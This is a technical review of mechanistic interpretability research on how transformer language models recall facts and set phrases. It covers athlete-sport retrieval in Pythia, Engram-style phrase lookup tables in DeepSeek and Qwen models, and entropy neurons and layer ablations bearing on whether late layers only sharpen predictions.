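*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is the most detailed attempt to explain such a retrieval. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers (numbered from 0), recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The model has already read the athlete's full name when it retrieves the sport, so this is recognition rather than completion.

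The researchers used 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This threshold reduces the number of lucky guesses in the sample. Without it, the model might guess correctly for a third of the athletes whose sport it had not memorised, and those names would be included.

By removing parts of the model, the Google DeepMind team reduced the process to three steps:

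1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the earlier parts of the name to the last name token.
2. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn the combined tokens into a vector that contains the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, above all one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

A linear formula derived from that head's weights identified the sport with about 90% accuracy after layer 6. Accuracy fell only a little when the researchers removed the rest of the prompt, or when they replaced each attention output from layer 2 on with its average. With both changes, accuracy was 85% after layer 6.

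For athletes with two-token names, a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the last, could replace the first step. The five feed-forward layers then produced the right sport for 86% of these athletes. The sum contains little direct information about the sport, so these layers must do most of the retrieval.

### Why one layer is not enough

As with "black hole", a plain sum of the parts isn't enough to identify the whole, and a neuron with a threshold doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Consider one that activates when *w* · *x* is greater than a threshold *t*, where *x* is the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector. If it activates for two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

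*w* · (Michael + Jordan) + *w* · (Tim + Duncan) > 2*t*

Exchanging the last names leaves the total unchanged:

*w* · (Michael + Duncan) + *w* · (Tim + Jordan) > 2*t*

At least one of these two terms must exceed *t*, so the neuron also activates for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The model could avoid this error by giving each player a separate neuron, or by first converting each full name into a new vector that isn't just the sum of the vectors for the first and last names.

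The Google DeepMind team tested a version of each solution. In the first, which they call single-step detokenization, many neurons each detect a combination of name tokens and add everything the model knows about the athlete. The neurons work in parallel, and several athletes can share a neuron. Three experiments contradicted this:

- When the researchers blocked the connections between the five feed-forward layers, performance dropped, especially for connections from layer 2. The layers therefore seem to build on each other's results.
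- They removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, such as his sport and his team. Neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between two years, 1984 and 1992.
- For each neuron that directly affected the sport, they measured how much more it responded to a full name than its responses to the two parts would predict. Typically only 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron itself (the median), so earlier layers must have combined the tokens already.

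The measure in the third experiment subtracts the effect of each name token on its own:

excess = *a*(Michael Jordan) − *a*(Michael, other surname) − *a*(other first name, Jordan) + *a*(neither)

Here *a* is the average activation. The excess is 0 if the neuron just adds its responses to the two parts and 1 if it is active only when both are present, as with the Eiffel Tower neuron.

In the second solution, called hash and lookup, the first few layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, and later layers match the code to a sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, they would process all names alike, and their outputs would reveal nothing about the sport. But a linear probe predicted the sport more accurately after each layer, though with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. The feed-forward layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown names made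 by recombining the athletes' first and last names.

The researchers found signs that the layers break up the sum of the two name vectors. If a layer treated the parts of a name separately, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the feed-forward outputs were 60–70% of the way from this result to having no additive structure. The hash-and-lookup hypothesis may therefore be partly right, but the researchers found this weaker version very hard to test.

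The difference between known and unknown names is the most relevant result for deciding between lookup and composition, because the unknown names recombine tokens from the known ones. The comparison is imperfect, since common first names may appear more often among real athletes than among the recombined names, and some recombined names may belong to people the model learned about in training. Larger outputs also don't show that the layers retrieve the right fact.

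One neuron in layer 5 did have an apparent meaning. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes and distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.89. When the researchers replaced its activation with the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified information that earlier layers had already retrieved, but its AUROC was still 0.83 when the researchers removed the directions associated with this role. In other texts it also responded to "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so it isn't an exact key for baseball.

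### A table as a description

Nanda and colleagues think they mostly failed to explain how the five layers work. In a later post, the Google DeepMind team argues that this may be unavoidable when a task requires pure memorisation. A network that learns a general rule computes useful intermediate results, such as edges in an image. But the sport an athlete plays is an arbitrary fact, and no intermediate property shared by many athletes helps determine it, so there may be no meaningful intermediate results to find between the name and the sport.

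They add that a lookup table can exactly describe any neuron with a finite set of possible inputs. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge corresponds to a table with those two entries. This holds even if the network has learned a general rule. Calling the five layers a lookup table therefore describes which outputs go with which names, but explains little about how the layers compute them.

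Recalling an athlete's sport from their name isn't quite pure memorisation either. A surname alone gives some information about the sport, and the model may have learned that names from certain cultures are more common in some sports. Idioms give fewer such clues, at least when researchers have removed those whose endings a model can guess from part of the prompt.

### Storing more phrases than neurons

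Recent theoretical work gives a reason for models to spread their memories over many neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) argues that storing one fact per neuron uses parameters inefficiently. In Pythia 2.8B, whose vectors have 2,560 dimensions, each neuron has 5,120 input and output weights, so this is what each fact would cost. The paper constructs a feed-forward layer whose capacity grows much faster:

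number of facts ∝ *W* / log *W*

where *W* is the number of parameters. The cost per fact then grows only with log *W*, although the formula leaves out a constant factor.

This layer is equivalent to a memory with a quadratic kernel, which squares the match between an input and a key. If the vectors for different name tokens are at right angles and have length 1, "Michael Jordan" has a match of 2 with its own key and 1 with the key of any other Michael. Squaring gives 4 and 1, so the right entry stands out more. The other Michaels still contribute, and ten of them would have a combined weight of 10, although their values may partly cancel. The layer therefore uses soft lookup to retrieve facts that are stored individually.

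Another construction shows that a layer can lead to the right answer every time even if it also gives wrong answers a positive score. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a feed-forward layer can recall the third part of any stored fact from the sum of the vectors for the other two, using three hidden units for each pair of subject and answer. In one step of the proof, the correct token scores 4 and a competing one scores 1, so the model answers correctly by picking the highest score. Both papers prove what such layers could do, not that trained models use these methods. They do show how a model can behave like an exact lookup table even though its layers produce graded scores.

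Soft matching also has the practical advantage of tolerating noise. *MLPs are Hebbians* notes that attention delivers noisy inputs to the feed-forward layer. A soft key could still retrieve the right value when the input was slightly different, whereas an exact key would fail. The near-synonym experiments on idioms found comparable tolerance in an attention head, which matched "pail" with "kicked" almost as strongly as it matched "bucket".

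### How much of the earlier text early layers use

In the Pythia experiments, removing the rest of the prompt made little difference to the sport, which fits lookup in the sense of retrieval that ignores context. In the last post of the series, the Google DeepMind team tested whether early layers ignore distant text in general. They took passages from the Pile and compared a token's vector when the model saw the full passage with its vector when the model saw only the last few tokens. They subtracted the average vector first, because otherwise all the vectors would look similar.

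When the model was given only the last five tokens, its vectors were much more similar to the originals in early layers than in later ones. The similarity declined gradually over roughly the first ten layers. It was below 1 even in the early layers, and usually not close to 1 even with ten tokens. The researchers call this a soft specialisation in nearby text.

Nearby tokens already affect the vector after the first layer. When the researchers gave the model only the current token, the similarity was much lower than when they kept the nearby tokens too. The current token alone therefore doesn't explain why removing earlier text changes early vectors so little.

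The results also depended on the type of token. With ten tokens of context, the vectors after the first layer were almost unchanged for word pieces and all but very common words. They changed more for common words such as "of", and most for punctuation. One possible reason is that the model has to combine a word piece with its neighbours before it can do much else with it, while at a comma it can start collecting information from further back. "Wales" and "ear" belong to the group that changed least, but "by", where the model has to predict "ear", may behave more like "of".

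Oh and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B also uses earlier context in its first layer when it interprets idioms. Early layers therefore seem to ignore most, but not all, distant text for many tokens. Even if they used no text before a phrase, that wouldn't show whether they look the phrase up, because a model could compose a new phrase from its words alone.

### Scaling the output of a layer

Busigin and Pinter make the most direct case against exact lookup. In Llama 2 7B, they scaled the output of feed-forward layer 1 by a factor α between 0 and 4. When they did this at the last piece of a split word, canonicity (their measure of how well the model rejoins the pieces) rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output removed (α = 0) to 0.95 at the normal scale (α = 1), then declined at higher values. Scaling the output at the first piece alone had almost no effect.

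They argue that a discrete retrieval would have produced a threshold, a plateau or a step, and conclude that the layer transforms its input continuously. But the factor α applies to the output, after the layer has compared its input with its keys:

scaled output = α Σᵤ *m*ᵤ *v*ᵤ

The activations *m*ᵤ are the same at every α. If the layer had found one exact match and returned its value *v*, the experiment would add α*v* to the rest of the vector, and the sum would also change smoothly with α.

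A small calculation shows that an exact lookup can even produce a similar curve. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1, the retrieved value has length 0.8 and is at right angles to it, and their sum is the correct vector for the word. The similarity to that vector is

(1 + 0.64α) / √(1.64 (1 + 0.64α²))

| α | Similarity to the correct vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
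| 2 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

The length of 0.8 is chosen to match the measured starting value, but the shape doesn't depend on it. The similarity rises until the value has its normal strength and then falls as the value begins to dominate. The calculation ignores the layers that follow, so it doesn't reproduce the measured peak of 0.95.

The experiment suggests that later layers can use a weak or excessive contribution from layer 1, and that they don't need a particular minimum. It can't show how layer 1 selected that contribution. Busigin and Pinter argue partly against Geva and colleagues, whose account already involves hundreds of partly active neurons. Such a soft lookup would produce a smooth curve in any test.

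### Changing the input instead

To test for exact lookup, one would have to change what the layer receives. Busigin and Pinter's pairs of split words would be suitable. Take the inputs to feed-forward layer 1 at "or" in err|or and po|or, after the rescaling step, and mix them in different proportions:

*x*(β) = (1 − β) *x*(err|or) + β *x*(po|or)

As β increases from 0 to 1, the input gradually changes from one word to the other. At each step, one would record the layer's output *y*(β) and calculate how far it had moved from its starting point towards the output for po|or:

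progress = (*y*(β) − *y*(0)) · (*y*(1) − *y*(0)) / |*y*(1) − *y*(0)|²

If the layer did an exact lookup, progress would stay near 0 and then jump to nearly 1 within a narrow range of β, whereas a gradual response would spread the rise over a wide range. The existing patching experiments cover only the two end values of β, because they replace one run's vector completely with the other's.

The measurement should be taken at the layer's own output, since later layers could smooth out a jump or create one. It should also be taken separately for each word. If every word had a sharp jump but at a different value of β, the average over thousands of words would still be a smooth curve.

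A gradual change would rule out exact lookup but not soft lookup or composition. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar combinations of the same tokens, as the Google DeepMind team did with names, could distinguish those two. For phrases, one could measure how far the response to "black hole" and "rabbit hole" exceeds what their separate words predict, then do the same for pairs that hardly ever occur, such as "rabbit coffee". If the layer only composed meanings, the excess should be about as large for the rare pairs. A much larger excess for the familiar pairs, in a direction specific to each phrase, would be good evidence that the layer had stored them.

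## Models given a table of phrases

If early layers use much of their computation to rebuild fixed phrases, a model that can look up those phrases in a table should need its early layers less. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested this idea in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) with Engram, a module that adds such a table to a transformer. They argue that a standard transformer has no direct way to look up a phrase, so it uses several layers of attention and feed-forward computation to imitate a lookup.

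The main experiments use mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. The largest model has 39.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token.

### From three tokens to a stored vector

Engram works at every position in the text, but only in one or two layers. At "Great" in "Alexander the Great", assuming that each word is one token, it takes these steps:

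1. It replaces each token with a simplified version that ignores capital letters and similar differences, which gives "alexander", "the" and "great". This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "the great", and the last three, "alexander the great".
3. A fixed formula, called a hash function, converts each sequence into a row number. There are eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own formula, so the result is 16 row numbers.
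4. It fetches the vectors stored in these rows and joins them into one long vector *r*. The model learns the stored vectors in training, like its other weights.
5. It compares *r* with the residual stream at "Great" and computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
6. It multiplies a transformed version of *r* by the gate and adds the result to the stream, just before the layer's attention step.

This vocabulary allows about 10¹⁵ triples, far too many for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases have to share rows. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the other seven, so their joined vectors usually still differ.

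If *h* is the current state, *d* its number of dimensions and σ the logistic function, the gate and the final addition are

α = σ(Norm(*h*) · Norm(*W*_K *r*) / √*d*)

addition = α *W*_V *r*

where *W*_K and *W*_V are learned matrices. Norm gives both vectors a length of √*d* (leaving out a learned rescaling), so the expression in brackets is √*d* times the cosine similarity. In the larger models *d* is 2,560, and small differences in similarity are enough to open or close the gate:

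| Cosine similarity | Gate |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 |

The gate can reduce the damage from shared rows and from ambiguous sequences such as "the great", which also occurs in "the Great Depression". Engram finds its rows by exact lookup, so "alexander the grand" leads to different triple rows from "alexander the great", but the context determines how much the rows contribute.

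The table can help with both completion and recognition. At "by", the rows for "play it by" can store a vector that favours "ear", and at "Great", the rows for "alexander the great" can store one that represents the king. The table is limited by its three-token window, though. Cheng and colleagues motivate their design with the Patchscope descriptions of "Diana, Princess of Wales", but the last three tokens at "Wales" don't include "Diana". A table of triples could supply the title "Princess of Wales" at once, but the model would still need other components to identify the person. Engram has a small convolution that mixes in retrieved vectors from a few earlier positions, which could carry some information about her name.

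### Where the table helps most

To find the best place for the table, Cheng and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They added a single Engram module with 1.6 billion parameters and varied its layer. They measured validation loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token in held-out text.

| Model | Validation loss |
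|---|---|
| No table | 1.808 |
| Table at layer 2 | 1.770 |
| Table split between layers 2 and 6 | 1.768 |

A single module worked best at layer 2 (counting from 1). Layer 1 was worse, and the benefit shrank as the table moved deeper. Cheng and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between supplying a phrase before the model has used layers to rebuild it and giving the gate context. At layer 1, the stream at "Great" has not yet been through any attention step, so the gate has no information about the rest of the text.

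One would expect this pattern if early layers normally rebuild phrases, but it could also arise because any useful information helps more when added early, since more layers can then use it. One could test this second explanation by adding a table of the same size that depends only on the current token and varying its depth in the same way. If that table also worked best at layer 2, the pattern would be only weak evidence that early layers rebuild phrases.

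The fall in loss from 1.808 to 1.770 means that the probability of the correct token rose by about 4% on average (geometric mean), but the model with the table also had 1.6 billion more parameters. In a larger experiment, on a model with 26.7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters the same. They reduced the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55 and gave the freed parameters to the table. The loss fell from 1.634 to 1.622, which means that the probability of the correct token rose by only about 1.2%.

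They also tried different ways of dividing parameters between experts and table. In models of about 10 billion parameters, the best division gave the table 20–25% of the weights that are inactive for any one token. Even with about 60% in the table, the model did roughly as well as one with experts only. A table indexed by two or three tokens can apparently replace much of what the removed experts would contribute to prediction, although similar performance doesn't mean that the table stores the same information.

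### Early layers that resemble later ones

Cheng and colleagues then examined the larger models, which have 30 layers each. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer, and measured the KL divergence between that prediction and the model's final output. The divergence was smaller in the models with a table, especially in the early layers.

The table therefore brings early readings closer to the final prediction. However, short token sequences predict the next token well, so a table that learned only which words tend to follow "of the" would also have this effect. The result also doesn't show what the early layers do in the model without a table, since the logit lens may miss information there.

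The next comparison doesn't require the two models to share coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar to each other. If the rows of *X* are one layer's vectors for a set of inputs, the matrix *K* = *XX*ᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of inputs, and *L* is the same matrix for a layer of the other model. Then

CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) HSIC(*L*, *L*))

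where HSIC measures how strongly the two sets of similarities vary together. The inputs were named entities, and the vectors came from the last token of each name. For every layer of the model with a table, the researchers found the five most similar layers of the baseline and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table in effect makes the model deeper.

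Averaging five layers can itself create a shift near the start of the network. If one compared a model with itself, the five layers most similar to layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, with an average of about 3. If similarity declined equally in both directions from layer 5, the average there would be about 5, and this effect alone couldn't explain a value of 12. But similarity may decline unequally. Comparing two baselines trained from different random starting weights would show how large a shift to expect without a table.

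Joining tokens alone probably doesn't explain a shift of seven layers, since Busigin and Pinter's rotary models gathered most of a three-piece word within about five. The table's vectors may also contain facts about the named person or place, which a model without a table would add after recognising the name.

High similarity doesn't show that layer 5 can do what the baseline's layer 12 does. The causal methods used on ordinary models could test this more directly. Researchers could block attention from "Great" to "Alexander" in the first few layers of both models and then ask each about the king. If the table has taken over combining the words of the name, accuracy should fall much less in the model that has the table.

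The benchmark results are only indirect evidence that the table frees layers for other work. With the total number of parameters held equal, adding the table raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the score rose only from 19.2% to 19.4%. If the table helped mainly by making room for more facts, one would expect the larger gain on PopQA.

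### Switching the table off

After training, Cheng and colleagues set the table's output to zero and left everything else unchanged. On factual tests, the model kept 29–44% of its original performance, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA's quiz questions. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided, it kept 81–93%. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts.

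They warn that this test puts the model in a situation that never arose in training, and that the mismatch may add noise, so they concentrate on the two kinds of task at the extremes. The mismatch probably didn't damage the model in general, since it could still answer most questions about a text. But the percentages aren't fully comparable, because some reading tests are multiple-choice and a model can score points by guessing.

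The test also can't show that an ordinary model needs a table for facts. The 27-billion-parameter model with a table scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, and keeping 29% of that with the table off would leave about 15%. The baseline of the same size scored 48.8% without a table. It stored the facts in its ordinary weights, whereas training gave the model with a table little incentive to store them there as well. Switching the table off therefore measures how much one model came to rely on it, but doesn't identify which layers of a standard transformer store the same facts.

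### Phrase tables in released models

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a commercial model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) announced it in September as a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters and did not mention Engram. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters in total. They use sequences of two, three and four tokens, and each table has about 16 million rows. DeepSeek removed the convolution because its benefit did not justify the added complexity.

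The modules are at layers 1 and 14 (counting from 0), the same positions as layers 2 and 15 (counting from 1) in the earlier 27-billion-parameter model. The technical report explains these positions by the need to balance memory use across machines during training, so they aren't further evidence about where phrases are best supplied.

In exact lookup, the row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is still running. According to LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind the SGLang software for running language models, the tables take up 189 GiB, but generating a token requires only a few rows. A feed-forward layer can't select its values in advance, because its keys respond to a vector that the model hasn't computed yet.

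In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the phrase table to zero in V4.1-Flash and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that has a similar table. The results table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this change.

| Test | V4.1-Flash | With rows at zero | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | With rows at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
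| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

V4.1-Flash kept 83% of its TriviaQA performance, compared with 29% in the earlier test by Cheng and colleagues. The same kind of module can therefore hold very different shares of a model's knowledge. In V4.1-Flash, the other weights seem to store many well-known facts, while answers about obscure subjects depend mostly on the table.

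The gate values are also higher for rare names. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 PopQA questions, Chen and colleagues calculated the importance of each retrieved row from the gate, the size of the stored vector and a factor for its table. In the pair tables of the early module, rows that had occurred more than 1,000 times in a sample of 115 million tokens made up 32% of the retrievals but 3.8% of the total importance.

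In V4.1-Flash, common sequences mostly have small gates, so the other layers may still process many of them. This complicates the argument that a table mainly spares early layers the work of recalling common set phrases. Cheng and colleagues show gates opening at "By the way", "Princess of Wales" and "Alexander the Great", but their model computes eight gates for each token, and they chose to display the ones that best matched this pattern. Gate sizes may also change during training. Chen and colleagues cite a small model in which the gate was larger for common sequences at first, but the difference shrank as training continued.

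Even an exact phrase can have different effects in different sentences. In the later module of V4.1-Flash, the total squared gate for one row retrieved by "a good" was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

### Learned keys and plain averages

Later variants test whether the benefits depend on storing particular token sequences. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a table whose keys come from the model's internal vectors. At each position, the module multiplies the vector by a learned matrix and records only whether each resulting number is positive. It then divides these yes-or-no values into groups of four, and each group forms a code from 0 to 15. The module uses the codes from two or three neighbouring positions to select rows. Each group has only 256 possible pairs of codes and 4,096 possible triples, so every combination can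 have its own row and the module needs no hash function.

They compared three models of about 2 billion parameters, each trained on 35 billion tokens. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model with Lngram scored 1.41 percentage points higher than the baseline, which had no table, and 0.62 points higher than the model with Engram. Both table modules used about 40 million extra parameters per token, but a smaller Lngram model also outperformed the baseline with fewer parameters, both in total and per token. They report that the logit lens and CKA again suggest useful information appears in earlier layers.

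Similar internal vectors can produce the same codes, so two differently worded phrases might select some of the same rows. This table, with keys computed from context, is closer to soft lookup and works at least as well as Engram in this comparison, so Engram's success doesn't imply that the early layers of ordinary models imitate an exact lookup.

Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, went further and removed the learned table altogether. Their module works with existing models and needs no training. At "Great", it averages the model's own input embeddings:

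*g* = (*e*(Alexander) + *e*(the) + *e*(Great)) / 3

It multiplies this average by its cosine similarity to the current state, or by zero if the similarity is negative, and adds a scaled copy of the result to the stream. The average ignores word order and contains no stored knowledge about the phrase as a whole.

In six models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. The largest gain, 6.6 points, was on a set of difficult science questions where the original model scored 26.8%, barely better than guessing among four options. On PopQA the gains were at most 0.3 points. Slightly better benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a module supplies stored phrases. The large losses on PopQA after zeroing the learned tables are much better evidence of stored content.

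Qu and colleagues also compared the averages with the internal vectors of Qwen3 8B. At the two layers where they add the averages, the cosine similarity was 0.31 and 0.14. It fell to 0.17 and 0.08 when they shuffled positions, and was about 0.01 for random tokens. They take this as a sign that the embeddings preserve local phrase structure. But some similarity is to be expected, because the average includes the current token, whose embedding is the starting state of the stream.

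### A table whose gates closed

Not every model uses its table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models trained by a single researcher. The larger, Metis-1.6 Logos, has about 10 billion parameters, and during pretraining it also had an Engram-style table with 1.77 billion. The gate formula included a learned constant that could open or close the gate regardless of the input, and training lowered this constant until the gates were almost shut.

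After pretraining, the average gate was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every place where either model used the table. Deleting the table from the final version of Logos changed the loss by less than 0.001, although the most probable next token changed at about 2.4% of positions. Vollmer released both models without their tables.

One reason Vollmer suggests is that the models didn't need the table to combine neighbouring tokens. Most of their layers are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of the text where a transformer would use attention. Each contains a convolution that mixes a token with the three before it, and two of these layers come before the table. When the table supplied its vector for "alexander the great", the stream at "Great" would already have contained information about all three words. If this explanation is right, it supports the view that a table replaces work that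 early layers can do. However, a convolution only combines the tokens, so the experts would still have to store what the phrase means.

Vollmer's other explanation is that too many sequences shared each row. The tables in Logos had about 1.7 million rows each, compared with 16 million in V4.1-Flash and 20 million in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Qwen model gets about a third of its PopQA accuracy from its table, even though it has recurrent layers of a type that normally includes short convolutions. This makes row sharing at least as plausible a cause as the convolutions. Vollmer didn't test the two explanations separately, which would require training one model without the early convolutions and another with larger tables.

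The training may also have contributed. A programming error made Vollmer's optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, differ from the intended one throughout pretraining. Vollmer therefore treats every conclusion about the models' design as conditional on this error. The next version is to have a 50-billion-parameter table for rare facts.

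## Whether later layers only sharpen the prediction

In the idiom study, the upper layers of GPT-2 mostly raised the probability of a word that already ranked first, which suggests that later layers only sharpen the prediction of earlier ones. But researchers use "sharpen" for several different changes, some of which can alter which word the model predicts.

### Four ways to change a prediction

In the strict sense, sharpening multiplies every logit by the same number *c*, which is greater than 1:

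*z*′_w = *c* · *z*_w

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If *c* is 2, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The order stays the same, but the ratio between any two probabilities is squared.

Other changes can raise the leading probability just as much. The table applies each of them to the same three tokens.

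| Change | New logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening with *c* = 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Suppressing the second token | 2, −1, 0 | 0.84, 0.04, 0.11 |
| New information that favours the first token | 3.2, 1, 0 | 0.87, 0.10, 0.04 |
| Revision in favour of the second token | 2, 3, 0 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |

New information might come from an earlier word, through attention in a late layer, or from a fact stored in a late feed-forward layer. The categories can overlap, since suppressing the top-ranked token also revises the prediction.

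Tracking the top token at each layer detects only revision. To tell the other changes apart, one has to plot many tokens' logits at a later layer against their logits at an earlier one. Sharpening would put all the tokens on a straight line with a slope of *c*. Suppression would put a few rivals below the line that the other tokens follow, and new information would put the token it favours above that line. Finding out where that information came from would also require an intervention, such as blocking attention in the late layers and checking whether the token falls back towards the line.

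Most studies track only the top token, the KL divergence from the final output, or the entropy (how spread out the distribution is). *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, combines the first two, treating early agreement with the final top token and a low KL divergence as evidence that later layers mainly sharpen the prediction. Agreement is the more useful sign, because the divergence could start high even if later layers only scaled up the logits. A nearly flat distribution is very different from a peaked one even when both have the same top token.

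### Neurons that scale all the logits

A layer can't sharpen a prediction by making the whole residual stream vector longer, because the rescaling step before the output matrix cancels the change. But it can scale the logits indirectly. Suppose that the final vector is the sum of a part *a*, which the output matrix reads, and a part *b* at right angles to it, which the matrix ignores. Rescaling divides both parts by the length of the whole vector, so

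*z* ∝ *W* *a* / √(|*a*|² + |*b*|²)

If |*a*| is 3 and |*b*| grows from 0 to 4, the total length grows from 3 to 5 and every logit shrinks to 60% of its value. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2 and 0, and the highest probability falls from 0.87 to 0.72. Shrinking *b* would sharpen the prediction.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that work this way in the last feed-forward layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and its output matrix shrinks vectors along about a dozen directions almost to zero. A few neurons, which the researchers call entropy neurons, have unusually large output vectors that lie almost entirely along these directions.

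To test the mechanism, the researchers set single neurons to their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the test with the rescaling factor held at its original value. Holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. In Llama 2 7B, too, setting entropy neurons to their average activation changed the entropy but rarely the top token.

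Entropy neurons are the clearest example of late components that change a model's confidence without changing its prediction, but the most influential one in the smallest GPT-2 makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of text twice in a row, so that it could copy the second half from the first. When they prevented this neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half, the entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right but preventing a very large loss when it is confidently wrong. Some other entropy neurons slightly increased the model's confidence in the same test.

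The amount of scaling also depends on the text. Disabling three induction heads substantially reduced the neuron's activation. The last layer therefore adjusts the model's confidence using information about how the prediction arose, in this case by copying.

They also found "token frequency neurons", which change each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency *f*:

*z*′_w = *z*_w + *s* (log *f*_w − average of log *f*)

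Here *s* depends on the neuron's activation and can be positive or negative. If it is positive, "the" gains more than "milk" and may overtake it. These neurons affect confidence, but they don't scale all the logits equally. Similarly, Lv and colleagues trace the late fall in probability for memorised facts partly to a push towards common tokens.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

If a layer only sharpened the prediction, removing it would never change the top token. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, but doing the same to the first layer ruined every model's predictions.

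Swapping the last two layers also left the output of some models close to random guessing, which is hard to explain if these layers only sharpen the prediction. But this doesn't prove that the last layer adds information about the next word, because it may only convert the vector into the coordinates that the output matrix uses. Without that conversion, the matrix couldn't decode even a finished prediction correctly.

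Swapping the last two layers of GPT-2 models left their predictions largely unchanged. The idiom ablations also used GPT-2, so the finding that upper layers rarely change the predicted word may apply less well to other model families. The last layer of GPT-2 still affects probabilities. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applied the logit lens and found that the probabilities of known next words changed sharply between the last two layers.

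Lad and colleagues combined their results with earlier research to propose four stages of processing:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deleting or swapping the first layer, and attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meanings from context | Linear probes identify the sense of a word best in the middle layers |
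| Prediction ensembling | Turns meanings into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about the middle of the model |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common near the end, and entropy falls |

Residual sharpening is closer to suppression than to scaling, despite its name. The researchers identified suppression neurons by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the output matrix and looking for neurons that strongly lower the logits of a few tokens and barely affect the rest. Such a neuron can change the order of the candidate tokens, including which one comes first.

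These neurons also carry information about particular continuations. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of 32 promoting and suppressing neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppressing neurons and did about as well as the model's own predictions. That would be surprising if the neurons only made an existing prediction more confident.

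In another experiment, the model ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network lowered the entropy, and repeating one at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. Sharpening would lower the entropy. But multiplying the logits can't turn a wrong top token into a right one, so an improvement on any test that scores the top token would mean that the repeated layers had also changed the ranking of the tokens.

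Later layers can revise a prediction by suppressing an answer when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a study of this by Francesco Ortu and colleagues. The attention heads that helped the model give the true answer did so by suppressing the false one, and the two answers competed mainly in later layers. The researchers raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50% by increasing just two attention weights in the smallest GPT-2 and three in Pythia 6.9B.

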